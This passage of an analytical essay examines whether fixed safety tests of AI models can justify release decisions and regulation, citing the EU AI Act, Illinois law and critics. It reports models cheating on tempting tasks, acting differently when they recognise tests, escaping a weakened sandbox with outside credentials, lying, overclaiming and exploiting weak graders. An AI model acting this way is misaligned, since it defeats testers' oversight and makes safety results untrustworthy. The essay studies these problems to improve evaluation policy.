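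This is better evidence than any count of how often models mention tests, because the researchers changed the models' awareness of being tested and saw their behaviour change. It isn't conclusive, since switching off patterns inside a model can have side effects. For example, a model that can no longer represent the idea of fiction may be worse at judging situations generally. Switching off an equal number of unrelated patterns would help to show whether the behaviour changed because of the change in awareness or because of side effects.

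Testers without access to a model's internals can vary the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
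| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 in both columns, so the two models rank the same with or without the line announcing the test. But the improvement looks much larger with the line. Fable 5.2 cheats a little over half as often as Fable 5.1 without it, and about an eighth as often with it. The line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare announcement of an evaluation did not.

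peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this was the single task that seemed most likely to reveal a difference. The same post gives a reason to distrust rankings, too. Over a whole benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet peralice's impression from other work was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that is right, the benchmark ranked the models correctly for the kind of trap it contained and misleadingly for dishonesty in general.

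Awareness is not always a plausible explanation for a good score. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 despite being less aware. Its awareness score of 36% is about the same as that of Mythos 5.1, which escaped over six times as often. Anthropic measured awareness on other transcripts, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that much of the improvement is real.

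A model can recognise every test without causing testers a problem, as long as it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. If testers can't stop models from noticing tests, they could measure how much noticing changes the models' behaviour by running the same items with and without a cue that the model is being tested, and publish both results.

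### When a clean result is reassuring

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued in July 2026 that a clean assessment is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. The same principle explains why, in the earlier example, a pass meant less as the test's detection rate fell from 60% to 20% to 5%. By Pan's argument, a developer has to show how likely its assessment was to find a problem, as well as report that it found none.

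Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for misaligned behaviour, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model very often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment, in either direction, without substantial further experiments.

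METR was similarly cautious about the same model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment. Anthropic partly agrees, and according to Kumari, its 2026 risk report says that evaluation awareness could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment and that the company's ways of measuring awareness are imperfect.

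A fixed test's past results can supply some of the evidence Pan asks for. Mythos 5 escaped in 39% of cases in the sandbox scenarios, so those scenarios can detect that fault in at least one model. A test that every model has always passed doesn't provide this evidence, because the models might not have the fault or the test might be unable to detect it.

The record is only useful for a new model if awareness of being tested hasn't eliminated the misbehaviour entirely. Fable 5.2 still cheated 7% of the time when the prompt announced a benchmark, and at that rate the chance of seeing no cheating in 100 independent runs is less than 1 in 1,000. The test would badly underestimate how often the model cheats but would still detect the problem. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in the unaltered scenario, so more runs of that scenario would probably only have produced more clean results.

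## How much a release decision or a law can rest on a fixed test

A developer with a clean result still has to decide whether to release the model, and lawmakers have to decide what to require of developers before release. Both can use a fixed test to block a release after a failure, permit one after a pass, or set safeguards according to the score. On a test of dangerous capability, a high score counts as a failure.

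### Blocking, permitting and setting safeguards

The right response to a result depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a defective model always causes a disaster if the developer releases it, and that holding the model back prevents the disaster but costs something in delay. If the chance of a defect is *p*, holding back is worthwhile when a disaster would cost more than 1/*p* times as much as the delay. In the earlier invented example, 10% of new models had a serious defect, so without a test the multiple is 10. A test result changes it:

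| Share of defects the test detects | After a failure, hold back if a disaster costs more than | After a pass, hold back if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 times the delay | 22 times the delay |
| 20% | 3.3 times the delay | 12 times the delay |

The second row describes a test that has gone out of date. A failure still lowers the multiple from 10 to about 3, which is a strong reason to stop. A pass raises it only from 10 to 12, so it should hardly affect the decision. The critics' main complaints (unlisted situations, narrow repairs, models that recognise tests) concern defects that a test misses, so they weaken a pass much more than a failure. But a test can also make models look worse than they are, which produces false alarms. OpenAI's agents, for example, respected warnings less often in a test than in production.

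If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay, neither pass justifies releasing the model. The chance of a defect would have to be below 0.1%, and passing the better test only lowers it to 4.5%. A developer facing that much harm needs other evidence before release.

The 2024 recommendations of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, fit this asymmetry. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, it wanted regulators to have the power to block releases that appear unsafe, but its associate director, Andrew Strait, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone.

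A test used to block releases can also end up being used to approve them. A developer whose model fails will usually retrain it and run the test again. If the developer then releases the model because it passes, the decision rests on a pass, which is weak evidence because the retraining may have fixed only the behavior tested. A rule that blocks releases therefore has to specify what lifts the block. For example, it could require the developer to explain the failure and show that the model passes a related test that was kept out of training.

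Setting safeguards by score combines the other two uses. In 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities in biology and needed strong safeguards, while the less capable Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and didn't. Anthropic needed only a reason to worry to add the safeguards to Opus 4, but to release Sonnet 4 without them it needed confidence that the model lacked the capability, which is much harder to get from a test. A false alarm does less damage here than when it blocks a release, because users still get the model, though it may refuse some requests needlessly. A missed danger is as serious here as after any other passed test.

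### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish the assumptions that connect their test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, unless publishing them would be unsafe. Developers would have to do this, and defend the assumptions to outside experts, before using the results to argue that the model is safe.

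Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The testers can't have somebody make one, so they set a proxy task, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed, and the model does badly. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the conclusion that the model is safe:

- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
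- A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one by some other route.
- The testers drew out everything the model could do.

They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, but they currently see no way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that people had missed and that doesn't require the skill the proxy measures.

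Predicting the dangers of future models requires seven assumptions. Three are versions of those above. The other four are that certain milder abilities must appear before the dangerous ones, that the gap between them is long enough for testers to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking is feasible if developers have to report honestly. But forecasters have no track record yet, and they may have few generations of models left to build one before models become dangerous.

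All the assumptions have to hold at once. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three hold and a 48% chance that all seven do. To be 99% sure of all three, a developer would have to be about 99.7% sure of each. Real assumptions overlap, so these figures are only illustrative. If an assumption is false, the test has not shown the model to be safe, though the model may still be safe.

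Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify the assumptions behind the tests. For high-risk systems, those assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They would still have developers run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results can be informative. That position is consistent with treating a failed test as a warning without accepting a passed one as sufficient reason to proceed.

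The proposal would improve the debate, because critics could see which claim to attack. But critics say nobody can establish the first assumption, that testers have considered every threat. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say developers cannot currently justify the assumptions about models acting on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore halt work on any system that might be dangerous when acting on its own. Under looser enforcement, companies might all submit the same stock paragraphs. Barnett and Thiergart don't say how high a "very high probability" is, although the rule's practical effect depends on it.

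They also wrote about capability tests. Behaviour tests would need a different list of assumptions, including that the test items resemble real use and that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

### Whether companies explain their results

Companies could explain their reasoning without waiting for a law. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post about models from the first half of 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman complains that they mostly don't. For example, OpenAI published four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on one, which OpenAI said was close to saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't explain why these scores meant that the models couldn't already give such help, or what scores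 would have led it to conclude that they could.

Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said of an earlier model that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier warning.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies' tests understated what their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models, though Anthropic warned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind once raised a reported score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating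 it to allow the model several attempts.

One reader replied that very high thresholds might be reasonable because current tests don't require a model to remember much over a long task or to learn as it goes. An excellent score might therefore be weak evidence of what the model could do in practice. That may be right, but Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make this kind of argument in their reports, where experts could check it.

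The 2026 reports only partly answer the criticism. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed most of its thresholds for AI research and explained what it would rely on instead. But after the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi had to ask what result would have crossed the next biology threshold. In September 2026, NPR reported that system cards could give little detail about how developers reached their results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall".

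Outside experts also have little time to check. SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release, cut back its plans to fit, and then got four working days. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review a developer's assumptions, and four days would be very little time for that too.

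### What the law requires

The main legal duties to test models or audit their developers come from *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with that article, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). None of them specifies a fixed test that a model must pass.

| | Testing method | Status in December 2026 |
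|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Open, but must follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and include adversarial testing | Applies since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Open, but must include open-ended testing | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Open; the developer defines its own thresholds | Signed in July 2026; framework and audits compulsory from January 2028 |

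The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The phrase "standardised protocols" favours tests that others can repeat. But a protocol can specify how testers work without fixing the questions they ask, and adversarial testers normally adapt their questions to the model. The article sets no pass mark. A company that doesn't follow the code or a future European standard has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

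The code gives fixed tests a limited role. It lists benchmarks as one of many possible methods, alongside others such as red-teaming and simulations. Companies that sign must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company that ran only fixed tests would break its commitment. They must also run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points throughout a model's life, and fixed tests suit this purpose well.

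Signatories define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on capability, and may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors such as testers failing to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose a developer's threshold on a test is 0.6, and outsiders have previously got scores 2.4 times as high as the developer's own, which is about the gap between METR's and Anthropic's results on RE-Bench. With a sensible margin, the developer would act once its own score reached 0.25.

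The code also requires some of what *Declare and Justify* recommends. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The signatory must include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for, but the justification goes to a regulator, while he, Barnett and Thiergart want the public to see the reasoning.

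According to a summary of the code by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must also use outside evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. NPR, however, says European law recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, presumably because companies can choose not to sign the code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, and it lists xAI for the safety chapter only.

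Illinois's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An independent auditor must check each year whether the company has complied. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for the states.

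The auditor checks the company's compliance, not the model's safety, so a company that chose weak tests, described them accurately and ran them as described could pass the audit. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The Act partly remedies this by applying the same penalties to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claimed a weak test had ruled out a danger could therefore be penalized, unless it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

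Leaving the method open is sensible, given how quickly the cybersecurity tests went out of date. A law that named one of them in 2025 would now require a test that leading models had beaten. But with the method open, the regulator has to judge whether a company's chosen evidence is any good. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting asked for reviews of the code about every two years and for 100 staff in the EU's AI safety unit. A two-year cycle is far too slow for updating test items but may be adequate for general methods, provided the staff can judge the tests in between.

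### What critics would rely on instead

Formal proof is the most ambitious alternative. Somani (2026), in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, argues that no test suite can cover infinitely many inputs, and that companies should invest in formal methods, which can prove that a system will never do certain things. He compares them to Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. Sampling partly answers his argument, as it does other arguments based on the number of inputs. But a proof, unlike a sample, covers every input within its scope, including those that are too rare to sample and those that attackers search for.

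A proof still needs a property that somebody has stated in advance, and Somani accepts this. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory, but nobody has defined misleading a user that exactly. Robodebt, one of Somani's own examples, was an Australian government system that sent people false welfare debt notices because it relied on invalid assumptions about how to average their income over time. A proof that the software calculated the averages correctly would not have prevented the false notices. Someone first had to see that the assumptions were wrong, and that person could equally well have written a test for them.

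Somani also concedes that the tools are immature. For now, proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that must never send a payment without a person's approval. Even there, a proof holds only if the real system matches the description used in the proof. Anthropic wrongly believed that its hacking tests had no internet access, and a proof based on that belief would not have held for the real tests.

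Limiting an agent's permissions requires less foresight about its behaviour. If an agent that pays invoices can spend no more than $500 a day, the company can lose at most $500 a day through the agent's payments, whether the agent misreads an invoice, falls for a fraud or fails in a way nobody has thought of. The company doesn't have to list those failures, but it does have to list the agent's powers and enforce the limit even if the agent looks for a way round it. The limit also makes the agent less useful, since it can't pay a $2,000 invoice without help. Spending limits don't stop a model from giving out harmful information, so for that risk a developer has to restrict who can use the model. The EU code suggests starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in.

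Monitoring after release covers the unlisted situations, because users bring them up, but a person or a program must still recognise the failures. An automated monitor needs a definition of misbehaviour, much as a grader does. The code's other suggestions, such as user feedback, anonymous reports and rewards for finding faults, rely less on definitions, since people can report that something seems wrong before anyone has named the problem. These methods work poorly for harms that users don't notice.

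Gradual release only helps with failures common enough to appear early. Suppose a model will have a million conversations a day after full release and fails in one of every 10 million. If the developer first gives it to 1% of users for 30 days, they will have 300,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing even one failure is about 3%. After full release, the first failure will come in about ten days on average. The company can correct a wrong refund and repair the model, but if the failure is decisive help with a weapon, monitoring will detect it too late. The developer may also be unable to withdraw the model if it has published the parameters and others have copied them.

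Of these alternatives, only halting development could prevent an unforeseen harm without anyone first identifying the behaviour, power or warning sign involved. In 2023 Korzekwa gave a reason to consider intervening that early. He argued that a common type of proposal for regulating AI treats it like a car or another product that becomes dangerous to the public when it leaves the factory, whereas a capable AI system could cause serious harm during development. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, because it happened during a test and even a good check at release would have come too late. Current rules partly address this risk. The EU code applies the decision about acceptable risk to development as well as release, and Illinois will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

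A halt also sacrifices more than any other alternative, because it blocks the benefits of safe models along with the harm from dangerous ones. Unless it is permanent or covers every model, somebody has to decide which models to stop and when work can resume. Barnett and Thiergart would allow work to continue if tests reveal no unacceptable danger and the developer can justify the assumptions behind the tests, so even their halt depends partly on test results.
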